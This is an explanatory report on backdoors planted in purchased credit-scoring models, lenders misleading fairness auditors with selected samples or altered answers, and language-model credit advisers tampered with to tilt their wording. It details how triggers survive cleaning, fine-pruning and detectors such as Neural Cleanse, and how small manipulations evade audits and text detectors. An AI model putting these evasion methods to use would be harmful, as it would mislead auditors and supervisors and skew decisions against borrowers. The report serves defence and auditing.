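2. For each new applicant, it picks two random points in the space of possible applications, both on a straight line with hers. Each point, taken alone, is equally likely to fall anywhere in the space.
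3. It has the model score these two points and never the applicant's own data.
4. It extends the line through the two scores to the applicant's position and reads off her score.
5. It repeats this with new points and takes the median.

Suppose the two points lie 10 and 15 units from the application, and the model gives them default risks of 24% and 21%. The risk falls by 0.6 percentage points per unit, so the applicant's own estimated risk is 30%. If her application contained a trigger, the model might have given her 1%, but the bank never ran the model on her application. The drawback is that this method magnifies small errors. If the two scores had been 24.1% and 20.9%, the estimate would have been 30.5%, an error five times as large as the error in each score.

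Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues have another method for data made up of yes-or-no answers. Any function of such answers is a weighted sum of patterns, each of which records whether the number of yeses in some group of questions is odd or even. The method assumes that the true relation consists of patterns with weights of at least a threshold τ, as in a shallow decision tree. An accurate model must contain these patterns whatever else the developer hid in it, so the bank can use the model to identify them. The bank then estimates their weights from its own data and builds a new model.

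The cleaned model is guaranteed to be accurate and essentially the same as a model from a clean source that the bank has defined without reference to the purchased one. With the yes-or-no method, the developer's influence on the cleaned model is negligible. With the basic linear method, each score lies within a set margin of the clean one, but the developer can still steer it within that margin. The cleaned model will still make mistakes, but the developer can't choose who benefits from them.

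### Do credit data meet the assumptions?

Both methods require the purchased model to be accurate, which the bank can test. They also rely on assumptions that credit data are unlikely to meet, about the true relation between inputs and outcomes and about how the inputs are distributed.

The theorems assume that all possible inputs are equally likely. Real incomes and debts cluster and depend on each other, and most random combinations of values are applications nobody would file, such as loans whose instalments don't match their amounts. A test on real applicants reveals little about the model's scores for such combinations. The developer could corrupt those scores without reducing the measured accuracy, and the linear method would then rely on the corrupted scores.

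The required precision is also unrealistic. In the basic linear theorem, the permitted error is the final margin divided by 20 times the number of inputs. For a margin of 2 percentage points and 68 inputs, the outcomes and the model's scores must lie within about 0.0015 percentage points of a linear relation in almost every case. Repayment is a yes-or-no outcome, so it can't lie that close to a predicted risk of 5% or 30%. An improved version allows random noise in the outcomes, but only if the noise is independent of the applicant. With defaults it isn't, because outcomes vary much more among borrowers with a 30% risk than among those with a 1% risk.

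The yes-or-no method tolerates an error of the order of τ², or about 0.01 if τ is 0.1. Pleiter, Tajalli and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks on Transformers for Tabular Data*, trained five kinds of model on 589,000 loans, and each model misclassified about a third of the loans.

Even a lender whose data met the assumptions might not need these methods. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues acknowledge that a bank can always discard the purchased model and train its own, so their methods are useful only if they take fewer resources than training a new model. Most credit models are small enough to train easily, provided the bank has the data.

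### What detectors achieve on financial tables

*DeBackdoor* (2025) groups detectors by whether the buyer has the full training data, a set of reference models, or only the purchased model. Most of these detectors were designed for images, and there is little evidence on loan data.

Pleiter and colleagues planted backdoors in models trained on the loan data. Nearly every triggered application got the attacker's chosen answer, while accuracy on ordinary loans hardly changed. The best defence was Spectral Signatures, which needs the training data. It records the model's internal response to each training record, finds the direction in which these responses vary most, and looks for a group of records that stands apart. On the loan data, Spectral Signatures separated poisoned records from clean ones, but it mostly failed when the attacker designed the trigger to evade this defence.

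They also tried searching for the trigger by varying one field at a time. But even in a clean model, one value of the field for a loan's risk grade pushed more than 90% of predictions to the same answer. The search would have reported this as a likely trigger, although it is how a legitimate risk grade behaves.

*CatBack* (Tajalli, Koffas and Picek, 2025) tested a stronger attack on five datasets, including 11,162 records from a bank's marketing campaign and 284,807 card payments. Neither of these involves loan approval, but both are closer to it than images are. Spectral Signatures found most of the poisoned records in the marketing data but failed in more than 75% of cases overall. On a census dataset with 520 poisoned records, a standard outlier detector flagged 520 records, none of them poisoned. Google's commercial training service gave no warning about the poisoned data, and the backdoor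 worked on 97% of triggered marketing records.

Tajalli and colleagues also report that Neural Cleanse, a well-known detector that needs no training data, missed every backdoor. For each possible decision, the tool estimates the smallest change that forces the model to make it. It scores each estimate by dividing its distance from the median estimate by 1.4826 times the median of those distances, and a score above 2 indicates a backdoor. With only two decisions, both estimates are equally far from their median, so the score is always 1/1.4826, or 0.6745. In the two-class tests, 11 of the 12 backdoored models scored between 0.66 and 0.68, as did most clean ones. The result is little evidence of how well the backdoor was hidden, because the tool can't work on a model that only approves or refuses.

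Fine-Pruning tries to remove a backdoor without identifying the trigger. It deletes the parts of a neural network that are least active on clean data and then retrains the rest briefly. Tajalli and colleagues tried it on two types of network:

| Data and network | Accuracy before → after | Triggered cases that get the attacker's answer, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing, FT-Transformer | 86.4% → 80.9% | 99.9% → 23.3% |
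| Bank marketing, SAINT | 85.9% → 86.9% | 100% → 100% |
| Card payments, FT-Transformer | 99.95% → 99.95% | 100% → 0.2% |
| Card payments, SAINT | 99.9% → 99.95% | 99.9% → 91.5% |

The bank can't tell which of these results it has, because it doesn't know the trigger and can measure only accuracy. On the marketing data, the network that lost accuracy was the one that improved. Attempting removal can also harm a model that has no backdoor. In *TARE* (2026), a group of defences lowered the accuracy of one such image model by about 2 percentage points on average.

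Detectors do better when the buyer has clean models for comparison. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) compares the changes that fine-tuning made to a model's parameters with those in clean models. The method flagged all the backdoored models tested. It also flagged two of the six clean models at first, but none after a correction. With only six clean models, the true false-alarm rate could still be almost 40%, and the tests did not use loan data.

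*Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (Berta, Danner and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a consumer authority orders a model from a provider and specifies the training data and method. The authority trains fewer than 30 models of its own, some clean and some with backdoors, and measures how far the provider's model is from the clean ones. This distance often separated clean from backdoored models completely, though only for images. A bank could run the same test with loan data if the vendor agreed to use the bank's data and training method.

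### Options for a bank

If the bank has enough repayment records, the safest option is to train its own model. This removes anything the vendor did to the parameters or the random numbers, but a model trained on the vendor's data will relearn any backdoor that data contains. *Online Gradient Boosting Decision Tree* (2025) shows that deleting the poisoned records from a model made of decision trees lowered the attack's success rate from 100% to that of a clean model. The bank first has to find those records, for instance by leaving out one data source at a time.

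A bank that wants to keep the purchased model can compare its scores with those of a second model trained on data the vendor never touched. Suppose the two models score one in 1,000 honest applicants at opposite ends of the scale. Among 10,000 applicants, they would disagree this way on about 10, and 20 customers with a trigger would raise the number to about 30. An increase that large would almost never occur by chance, and a loan officer can review 30 files. The impossibility theorems don't rule out this check, because they are about finding a triggered input in advance, and here customers submit the triggered applications themselves. However, the check could fail if the vendor sold the trigger only to borderline applicants, on whom honest models often disagree.

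Input smoothing means adding random noise to an application, scoring several noisy copies and combining the results. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues showed that it can neutralise a backdoor if the bank knows how much a trigger can change an application. But a vendor who knows how much noise the bank adds can design a trigger that survives it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues reject smoothing as a defence against planted backdoors, because the vendor can corrupt the model's answers for all the nearby applications too. Rounding the loan amount to the nearest $100 and writing every address in a standard form would still be worthwhile, because these steps take little effort and destroy triggers hidden in the last digits or the spelling. They do not destroy triggers made of ordinary values in several fields.

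Further training doesn't reliably remove a backdoor either. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that their signature-based backdoors can survive it. When Tajalli and colleagues retrained two backdoored models on census data that had partly drifted, the trigger still worked 99% of the time on one and 19% on the other.

In principle, the bank can also ask the vendor to prove cryptographically that it trained the model with an agreed method on agreed data. The proof has to cover the random numbers used in training, since tampering with those alone is enough to plant the white-box backdoors. The bank should therefore supply the random numbers or generate them jointly with the vendor. Producing the proof takes considerably more computation than the training. The proof also helps only when the bank is buying just computing power, because a vendor that chooses the data and method could build the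 backdoor into them and still prove that it followed them.

A simpler check is to obtain the data, code and random seeds and repeat the training. The retrained model may still differ slightly from the purchased one because, as Berta and colleagues note, parallel computing and numerical effects make exact reproduction difficult. The bank therefore has to allow for the normal variation between training runs. Some newer models also receive example records with each application, and *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes backdoors in those examples instead of the parameters. For these models, the bank also has to check where the examples come from.

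A bank with too few records to train any model can't use most of these options, but it can buy a second model, trained on different data, from another vendor and compare the two on live applications. The models would then give different results for a customer with a trigger for one of them, unless the trigger also worked on the other.

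## Audits in which the lender controls the data or the answers

A bank can deceive the people who audit its lending model. Suppose the model approves 60% of men and 44% of women, and an outside auditor wants to know whether it treats the two groups equally. The bank can send her a sample of records in which the two rates are closer together, or change some of the model's answers before she receives them. Neither deception would show up in a check of the model's fingerprint or a replay of its decisions, because the model itself is unchanged.

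### The lender, the auditor and the supervisor

*Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (Lafargue, Monteiro and colleagues, 2025) describes an audit with three parties. The lender holds the full data and the model, and gives the auditor some of the records together with the model's decisions. The auditor calculates a measure of unequal treatment from those records alone. A supervisor, such as the French banking authority ACPR, may later demand the full data and check whether the auditor's sample was representative.

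The usual measure is the disparate impact ratio:

ratio = positive decisions in the group with the lower rate (%) / positive decisions in the group with the higher rate (%)

For the bank above, the ratio is 44/60, or 0.73. The bank would fail under a common threshold of 0.8, which comes from American guidelines on hiring.

In a selected sample, every record is real and shows the model's actual decision, but the bank misleads the auditor by leaving other records out. Comparing the sample with the full data can reveal this. With altered answers, the bank tells the auditor that the model approves someone whom it would refuse. This can happen even if the auditor chose every question herself and her sample is perfectly representative. To detect it, she has to know what the model decides for ordinary customers.

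### Seven tests of a sample

Lafargue and colleagues gave the supervisor seven statistical tests. Two use the KL divergence and two use the Wasserstein distance; in each pair, one test covers whole records and the other covers only the group and the decision. Two more use maximum mean discrepancy, and the last is a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test of the decisions.

The Wasserstein distance measures how much work it takes to turn one distribution into another, counting both how many records have to move and how far. In the ten-band example, moving 1% of applicants from the lowest band to the highest takes 0.01 × 9 = 0.09 bands of movement per applicant. Moving them to the next band takes only 0.01. The KL divergence is the same in both cases, because it ignores how far apart the bands are. (The study squares the distances, which gives long moves even more weight.)

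Maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, starts from a similarity score for each pair of records. Its square is

average similarity within the sample + average similarity within the full data − 2 × average similarity between the two

Suppose there are two types of applicant, and two records have a similarity of 1 if they are of the same type and 0 otherwise. The full data contain equal numbers of each type, and the sample contains 60% of one and 40% of the other. The average similarity is 0.52 within the sample, 0.50 within the full data and 0.50 between the two, so the squared MMD is 0.52 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.02. With a 50–50 sample it would be zero.

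For every test except Kolmogorov–Smirnov, the supervisor finds the threshold by experiment. She draws many random samples of the same size from the full data, measures how far each one is from the full data, and rejects the bank's sample if it is further away than 95% of them. Each test therefore rejects about 5% of honestly drawn samples. If the seven tests were independent, an honest bank would fail at least one 30% of the time. Their results are correlated, so the real figure is lower, but a supervisor should measure it before she treats one failed test as evidence of fraud.

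### What passed the tests

The study used seven public datasets and trained a neural network on each. The full data were 5,000 records for Adult, the older of two income datasets, and 20,000 for each of the others. The simulated lender knew which seven tests the supervisor would use and looked for the sample with the highest ratio that passed them all.

| Dataset | True ratio | Highest ratio that passed, sample of 10% | Highest ratio that passed, sample of 20% |
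|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Account Fraud | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Income | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Travel time to work | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Adult | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Mobility | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Employment | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| Public coverage | 0.32 | 0.35 | None above the true ratio |

Each figure is the best result from 100 random draws per setting, so it reflects what a persistent lender could achieve. Limiting the lender to one submission would not help much, because the lender can run the tests privately before submitting. Where an undetected sample existed, Lafargue and colleagues typically found one within four draws.

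On two of the three datasets where a sample reached 0.8, the true ratio was already close to 0.7. The third, Bank Account Fraud, contains artificially generated records, and its true ratio was as low as those of the datasets on which the tests worked well. Unlike their models, its model makes a positive decision in only about 1% of cases, so a sample of 2,000 records contains about 20 positive decisions.

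If the two groups are equally large, about 15 of the 20 positive decisions in a typical honest sample fall in one group and 5 in the other. A sample with 10 in each group has a ratio of 1.00, although it differs by only five positive decisions per group. The total is still 20, so the result of the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test does not change.

The KL divergence for group and decision is about 0.0013. Multiplying this by twice the number of records gives 5.3, and 5% of honest samples exceed 7.8, so the altered sample passes. With 4,000 records, the result is 10.6 for a ratio of 1.00, which fails, and 6.4 for 0.80, which passes. The highest ratio that would pass is about 0.86. Lafargue and colleagues found 0.85 without the MMD tests and 0.80 with them. On the other datasets, the MMD tests made almost no difference.

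The public coverage data are the opposite case. The study does not report the share of positive decisions in these data. If it was 30%, again with equal groups, a sample of 2,000 would contain 600 positive decisions, about 455 in one group and 145 in the other. For a ratio of 0.8, the split would have to be about 333 and 267. A sample with that split would have a test statistic of about 160, twenty times the threshold.

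The positive decisions in Bank Account Fraud appear to be fraud flags, not approvals. If so, the ratio of 0.35 means that the model flags one group almost three times as often as the other. If the auditor instead counted the customers the model did not flag, the rates would be about 99.5% and 98.5%, and the ratio would be 0.99. The auditor therefore has to choose which outcome to count before she sees the data, or the bank can pass by counting unflagged customers.

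### Better checks on a sample

A supervisor who has the full data can calculate the ratio on all of it, which gives 0.35 for the Bank Account Fraud dataset. The tests are still useful for showing that the bank's sample was misleading, which is a separate offence from running an unfair model.

A test of the ratio itself works better for this than a general comparison of distributions. In the example with equal groups, one group should have about 5 of the 20 positive decisions. The chance that an honest sample gives it 10 or more is 1.8%, so the supervisor would reject the sample with a ratio of 1.00 that passed the KL test. A sample with 9 and 11 positive decisions, a ratio of 0.82, would still just pass. With 40 positive decisions, the highest ratio to pass this test would be 0.60, compared with about 0.86 for the KL test.

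An unfair model can also pass by luck when the sample is small. In the same example, about one in 20 honest samples of 2,000 records has a ratio of at least 0.8. With 4,000 records, about one in 140 does. A bank that may choose among several honest samples can submit one that passes, so the auditor should draw the sample herself or supply the random seed. She should also base the sample size on how many positive decisions it will contain, rather than on the number of records.

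Looking up every submitted record in the full data catches a cruder deception, the use of invented or edited records, with little effort and no statistics. The tests based on the KL divergence also rejected every sample with such records on three datasets, including Bank Account Fraud. The divergence becomes infinite if the sample contains a record that doesn't occur in the full data.

All these checks assume that the data from which the sample is drawn are complete. If the bank deletes the records of women it refused before the supervisor arrives, the sample can represent the remaining data perfectly. The supervisor needs an outside count for comparison, such as the number of credit reports the bank bought from a credit bureau.

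### Canary queries

An auditor who chooses her own questions avoids samples selected by the bank, but the bank can still change the answers. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh et al., 2026) cites a 2025 Reuters report that Meta monitored the search terms Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements in its public ad library. Meta reportedly ran the same searches itself and deleted what the regulators would find, so their searches showed fewer scam advertisements than ordinary users saw.

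A bank can pass a fairness audit by misreporting very few decisions. Suppose an auditor sends the bank 1,000 applications, 500 from men and 500 from women, and the model would approve 300 of the men and 220 of the women. If the bank reports 20 of the refused women as approved, the ratio of the women's approval rate to the men's rises from 0.73 to 0.80 and the bank passes. The overall approval rate rises only from 52% to 54%, which gives a population stability index (PSI) of 0.0016.

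A canary query is an audit question whose correct answer the auditor already knows. She mixes canaries with her other questions, and if the bank changes the answer to one of them, she has caught it. With n questions, m changed answers and k canaries, the probability of catching the bank is

1 − (1 − qm/n)ᵏ

Here q is the probability that the bank can't tell a canary from an ordinary question. If q is 1, the bank is as likely to change its answer to a canary as its answer to any other question. If q is 0, the bank recognises every canary and changes none of those answers, so the auditor never catches it.

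In the example, m/n is 2%. With q = 1, an auditor using 20 canaries detects the changes with probability 1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.33, and one using 150 does so with probability 0.95. If the bank recognises one canary in five, q is 0.8 and the auditor needs about 186 canaries to reach 0.95.

The formula assumes that the bank is equally likely to change any answer, but the bank has no reason to change the answers for women the model already approves. It gains by approving refused women or refusing approved men, so the auditor can place her canaries in those two groups. If the bank changes 20 of the 280 refusals of women, each has a 7% chance of being changed, and 41 canaries among them give a 95% chance of detection. If the bank refuses men instead, it has to change 25 of 300 approvals, and 35 canaries among those are enough. The auditor therefore needs 76 canaries in total, about half as many as with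 random placement.

Good canaries, test cases whose answers the auditor already knows, are harder to find for loans than for some other uses of AI. Godinot and colleagues suggest asking crowd workers for the correct answers or querying the firm's public service. Crowd workers can judge whether a message is hateful, but they can't know whether a particular bank would approve a particular applicant. The known answer also has to be the live model's decision, not whether the borrower later repaid, because even an unmanipulated model gets some borrowers wrong. That leaves the auditor with decisions that real customers received, or decisions on applications the auditor files through the bank's ordinary website.

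Past customers are a weak source of test cases, because the bank can look up their names in its own records and answer truthfully for them. Fresh applications are harder to recognise. The auditor also has to make sure that the model hasn't changed between the two answers being compared, since a routine update could alter one without any deception.

### Hiding the audit questions

Godinot and colleagues propose a way to get more out of the same canaries. The bank has to answer many more questions than the auditor will read, and it never learns which ones she reads:

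1. The bank and the auditor agree on a large set of applications, say 10,000.
2. The bank runs its model on all of them and stores the answers. It sends the auditor a cryptographic digest, which plays the same role as a fingerprint and prevents the bank from changing an answer later.
3. The auditor picks 1,000 applications at random, including her canaries, and retrieves only those answers.
4. She calculates the unfairness and checks the canaries.

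The third step uses private information retrieval, a method for reading one entry of a database without revealing which one. Suppose the bank's database holds four answers, 1, 0, 0 and 1, and the auditor wants the fourth. She sends the bank the list 0, 0, 0, 1 with each number encrypted. The bank multiplies each answer by the matching encrypted number and adds the results, all without decrypting anything. The sum is an encrypted 1, which only the auditor can decrypt.

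The auditor still sees only 1,000 answers, so the bank reveals no more about its model than in an ordinary audit. With a database of 128 kibibytes, which can hold about a million yes-or-no answers, one retrieval took about a millisecond and used 8 kibibytes of data, so a thousand would take about a second. With a database of 8 gibibytes, each retrieval took 3.6 seconds. These times exclude preparation. The bank also has to run its model ten times as often as in an ordinary audit of 1,000 questions.

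Hiding the questions makes cheating riskier because the bank no longer knows which answers count. If it changes 2% of the 10,000 answers, the ratio in the whole set is exactly 0.80, and a random sample of 1,000 falls below that about half the time. To pass with 95% probability, the bank has to change about 420 answers, or 4.2%. The probability of catching it with 20 canaries then rises from 0.33 to 0.58, and the number of canaries needed for a 95% chance falls from 150 to about 70.

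Detection depends more on the share of answers that the bank changes than on the size of the larger set. A bank willing to accept a 50% chance of failing the audit could therefore still change only 2% of the answers. Without canaries, hiding the questions detects nothing, because a bank that makes all 10,000 answers look fair will pass no matter which ones the auditor reads.

In one experiment, Godinot and colleagues used data on 30,000 credit card customers and assumed that the firm wanted to hide half of the difference between men and women. In an ordinary audit, the firm had to change 38 of 6,750 answers, and 50 canaries had a 20% chance of catching it. With hidden questions, the firm changed 152 of 13,500 answers, and the chance rose to 36%. Both probabilities assume q = 0.8.

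This near doubling is partly a result of the study's set-up. In all seven settings the study reports, its cautious formula for sampling error required more correction than was possible, so the simulated firm removed the whole difference between the groups. That means changing twice the share of answers needed to remove half the difference. A firm that calculated its sampling error more exactly could probably change fewer answers.

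Manipulation remains hard to detect when one group is small, because changing a few answers shifts that group's average a lot. In a dataset of online messages where the smaller group made up 8%, an audit with 50 canaries caught the firm less than 3% of the time, even with hidden questions. The agreed set also has to resemble the bank's real applicants, or a fair result on it is weak evidence that the bank lends fairly.

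### Private labels and a second source

An auditor without canaries can compare the bank's answers with other evidence. The methods need different kinds of access:

| Method | What the auditor needs | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Canary queries | Decisions that the live model gave to ordinary applicants | The bank recognises the canaries |
| Hidden questions | Canaries, and a bank that runs the protocol | The agreed set isn't representative, or one group is small |
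| Private labels | Her own secret set of cases with true outcomes | The bank knows the set, or outcomes are hard to predict |
| Second source | A view of the decisions that real customers receive | The bank recognises the auditor, or influences how she matches the sources |

*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) studies audits that use private labels. The auditor asks the bank about cases whose true outcome she knows, such as whether the borrower repaid. She expects an error rate close to that of a good model. If the answers are fair but contain too many errors, she suspects that the bank has changed them. The labels have to stay secret, because a bank that knows them can choose answers that are both fair and accurate enough to avoid suspicion.

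In experiments on employment data and celebrity photographs, a firm could hide differences of 10 to 20 percentage points between groups. When the number of questions increased from 100 to 5,000, the difference it could hide shrank to zero for the easy task of telling whether a person in a photograph was smiling. For both employment models, some of the difference stayed undetectable because even good models often make mistakes about who has a job.

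Loan repayment is also hard to predict. In the example with 1,000 questions, suppose an honest model makes 150 errors, a number that would vary by about 11 from one set of questions to another. If all 20 changed answers were wrong, the errors would rise to 170, which is suspicious but far from proof. If half of the 20 women would have repaid, the number of errors would not change. The auditor also rarely has true outcomes for refused applicants, whose answers are the ones the bank wants to change.

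With a second source, the auditor compares the answers she gets with decisions the bank shows its customers. Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues (2023) allow for differences in how the two sources record data in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*. For example, the audit interface might list each applicant's gender, while the public website shows only names. The auditor then has to guess gender from names, and some wrong guesses will look like manipulation. She flags the bank only if there are more mismatches than wrong guesses would explain.

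The study's test used a model of American incomes with a disparate impact ratio of 0.24. To appear fair, the simulated firm had to change about 32% of the negative answers for women to positive ones. The auditor guessed gender correctly for 94.2% of names. The study reports that the auditor detected the manipulation 70% of the time with 127 comparisons and every time with about 340. The 70% figure is hard to reconcile with the study's own formula, which gives a probability of detection close to 100% for those numbers.

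A bank that changes only 2% of its answers is much harder to catch this way. If the two sources match perfectly, one mismatch proves that the bank changed an answer, and 150 comparisons give a 95% chance of finding one, as with canaries. If 5.8% of honest answers already look like mismatches, the changes raise that rate to only about 7.6%. The auditor would then need roughly 2,150 comparisons for the same chance of detection at a 5% false-alarm rate. Improving the match between the sources is therefore usually worthwhile before collecting more data.

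The auditor must measure the rate of wrong guesses from sources outside the bank, such as a census. If the bank supplies the rate, it can claim one high enough to explain the mismatches that its own changes cause. The bank must also be unable to recognise the auditor when she collects customers' decisions, or it will show her the same altered answers.

### A different model after the audit

Even an audit in which the bank answers every question truthfully covers only the model that gave those answers. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate how unfair a firm can become afterwards if it keeps the same answers for the audited cases and changes others. They measure unfairness by the difference between the two groups' approval rates. In the worst case, a firm can increase it by at least

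(N − B) / s

where N is the number of people whose answers the firm could change to widen the difference, B is the number of people the auditor checked, and s is the size of the larger group.

Suppose a bank has 5,000 male and 5,000 female applicants, and the audited model approves 60% of the men and 50% of the women. To widen the difference, the bank could approve the 2,000 refused men and refuse the 2,500 approved women, so N is 4,500. If the auditor checked 1,000 people, the bank could still widen the difference by at least (4,500 − 1,000)/5,000, or 70 percentage points. This minimum applies when all 1,000 are among those 4,500. If her sample must contain equal numbers of men and women and show roughly the true difference, the bank can add about 80 points.

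Such a model would refuse nearly all women and approve nearly all men, so no bank would run it. The theorem assumes a firm that can give any answer to any applicant and wants only to widen the gap. When Verma and colleagues tested ordinary models on three datasets, including German Credit, the increases were always smaller than the formula gives. Checking more people made the increases smaller but did not eliminate them.

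The formula treats the audited answers as the only constraint on the bank, but an auditor can add others. She can take a fingerprint of the whole decision system during the audit, including any rules that override the model's answers, and later compare it with a fingerprint of the system in use. She also needs to repeat the audit after every retraining, even if the bank is honest. Lafargue and colleagues report that retraining the same kind of model with a different random seed sometimes changed its disparate impact ratio by more than 0.1, enough to turn a pass into a fail.

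To catch overrides that no fingerprint covers, the auditor can keep filing ordinary applications after the audit and compare the lender's decisions with the audited version's output on the same cases.

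## Language-model advisers with tilted wording

A tester with a trusted copy of a credit-scoring model can rescore an application and investigate any unexplained mismatch. This doesn't work for a language model that writes credit opinions, because even an untampered service produces a different text every time. Suppose a bank buys such a service, and someone has tampered with it so that it uses words like "stable" and "positive" slightly more often than the approved model would. Every figure in the opinions is correct and every sentence reads naturally, so a reviewer can't point to a wrong word, and the tilt appears only as a difference in word frequency across many opinions.

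### How a language model writes an opinion

A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. For each position, the model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the text so far. The service's software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities and adds it to the text.

Suppose an opinion begins "The company's outlook is", and the model gives "stable" a probability of 40%, "uncertain" 25% and "positive" 15%, with the rest spread over other words. Two unmanipulated runs will produce different words more than 70% of the time. After "uncertain", the next sentence will probably explain the uncertainty, so the two opinions will differ more as they continue.

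A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At zero, the software always takes the most probable token, but the texts can still differ. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which 1,000 runs with the same input at temperature zero produced 80 different texts. This happens because computers round numbers, so the order of additions can change the result. A computer that keeps only three digits calculates (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 as 100, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) as 101. Real computers keep more digits, but the order still matters, and it changes with the number of requests the server is handling. When two tokens are almost tied, a tiny rounding difference decides which one ranks first.

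Banks therefore can't validate such a model by checking that it gives the same output every time. Informa Connect's *How to validate AI outputs without a right answer?* (2026) advises them to run the model many times on a fixed set of cases and report how much the results vary. Its example is an average faithfulness score of 0.88 with a standard deviation of 0.04 over twenty runs, where faithfulness means how well the sources support the text. Repeated runs can show that the service has changed since the last validation. But if someone tilted the service before the first run, the bank will treat the tilted wording as normal.

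Fact-checking doesn't reveal a tilt either. *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation* (2026) compared 77,272 claims in 1,440 AI-written memos with their official source documents. One memo on Home Depot described sales growth as "not disclosed" in three sections, although the earnings release gave it as 0.8%. A claim-by-claim check catches errors like this, but not a preference for "stable" over "uncertain" where the facts support both.

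### Five extra words per report

Yao, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Invisible Manipulation Channels in AI-Assisted Financial Advisory* that the rate of favourable keywords in AI-written credit opinions nearly doubled, from 0.012 to 0.022 per token, without triggering any of six black-box detectors. At these rates, a 500-token opinion would contain about 11 favourable keywords instead of 6. The text's watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that identifies who generated it, also stayed intact, so a valid watermark is not evidence that the wording is honest.

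One opinion is too short to show the tilt reliably. If keywords occur independently, a bank that flagged every opinion containing at least 11 of them would flag about 4% of honest opinions and miss almost half of the tilted ones.

Yao and colleagues conclude that detecting the manipulation from the text requires impractically large samples. They argue that the KL divergence between honest and manipulated text can be as small as the manipulator likes, and that the number of samples grows as the divergence shrinks. Both statements are true, but a smaller divergence also leaves less room for a tilt. At the rates they measured, a comparison with a trusted baseline needs

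n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² · (0.012 · 0.988 + 0.022 · 0.978) / (0.022 − 0.012)² ≈ 2,600

tokens on each side for an 80% chance of detection with a two-sided test at the 5% level. That is five or six opinions of 500 tokens from the service and as many from the trusted copy.

The experiment produced more text than this, with 50 prompts per condition. If each opinion had about 500 tokens, each condition had 25,000 tokens, and the difference in keyword rates was nearly nine standard errors, large enough for anyone counting the right words to detect.

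The theoretical argument is also weaker than it looks. It treats a divergence below 0.5 per token as hard to detect, but at 0.5 the paper's own formula gives a minimum sample of ln(20)/0.5, or about six tokens. The keyword counts alone have a divergence of about 0.0034, which gives a minimum of about 900 tokens.

The sensitivity of the six detectors is also unclear. They flagged nothing in tests where the paper reports keyword rates of 0.22 to 0.50. If these rates measure the same thing as the rates of 0.012 and 0.022, up to half of all tokens were favourable keywords, and a person reading the text would have noticed. Otherwise, the paper uses one name for two different measures.

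### When more text is necessary

The figure of 2,600 tokens applies when the tester has a trusted baseline, knows the keywords, and can treat tokens as independent. In practice, favourable words cluster. An opinion on a strong company may use "stable" five times, and one on a weak company not at all. If tokens were independent, the keyword count in honest opinions would have a standard deviation of about 2.4. If the actual standard deviation is 5, the tester needs about four times as much text.

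She may not know the keywords either. Suppose the tilt affects ten words equally and she tests 1,000 candidate words one by one. To avoid many false alarms, she needs much stronger evidence for each word, and the change in each is only a tenth of the total. Testing a broad list of opinion words as a group takes less data, even if the tilt doesn't affect most of them.

| Situation | Tokens on each side | Opinions of 500 tokens |
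|---|---|---|
| Keywords known, tokens independent | 2,600 | 5–6 |
| Same, but the honest keyword rate is known exactly | 1,100 from the service only | 2–3 |
| Keyword counts vary twice as much between opinions | 11,000 | 22 |
| Broad list that makes up 5% of honest text | 8,200 | 16–17 |
| No list, 1,000 words tested separately | 31,000 | 62 |
| Keywords known, but only one opinion in five is tilted | 50,000 | About 100 |

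Each row changes one assumption, and a real case may combine several changes. Even so, a bank that generates hundreds of opinions a month could collect this much text quickly. The tester can also remove much of the clustering by having the service and the trusted copy write about the same companies and then comparing the results company by company.

Yao and colleagues acknowledge that they used small models, with 7 billion parameters, and only three prompts each in the tests that compared models and watermarks. They also note that they measured how often words occurred, not whether a rating changed, so the experiment doesn't show whether five extra favourable words would affect a lender's decision. Their claim covers only detection from the text, and they accept that large-scale manipulation might show up in market prices.

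### Comparing a service with a trusted copy

A tester who doesn't know what to look for can compare the whole distribution of texts. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) did this in *Model Equality Testing* for services that run publicly available models. Such a service may have altered the model to save money, for instance by quantisation, which stores the parameters with fewer digits. The tester sends the same prompts to the service and to her own copy of the model and collects several answers from each.

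The test uses maximum mean discrepancy, the measure that the supervisor used on lenders' samples. Here, the similarity of two texts is the number of positions where their tokens match. For example, "The outlook is stable" and "The outlook is uncertain" have a similarity of 3. The tester can estimate how large a discrepancy would arise by chance by shuffling the texts between the two groups many times and recalculating the discrepancy each time.

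With 25 prompts, an average of ten answers per prompt and up to 50 tokens per answer, the test detected alterations with a median probability of 77.4% at a 5% false-alarm rate. It nearly always detected the substitution of a model from a different family, and it detected about three in four substitutions within the Llama family. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services in the summer of 2024 for less than $1 each and found that 11 differed from the published model, compared with the one or two expected by chance.

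Those 250 answers contain up to 12,500 tokens, almost five times as many as the keyword test needs in the simplest case. A general test needs more text because it must allow for every possible difference, and a tilt that affects one token in a hundred changes the overall similarity very little. The tester can run both tests on the same text if the prompts ask for credit opinions. Gao and colleagues used Wikipedia extracts instead.

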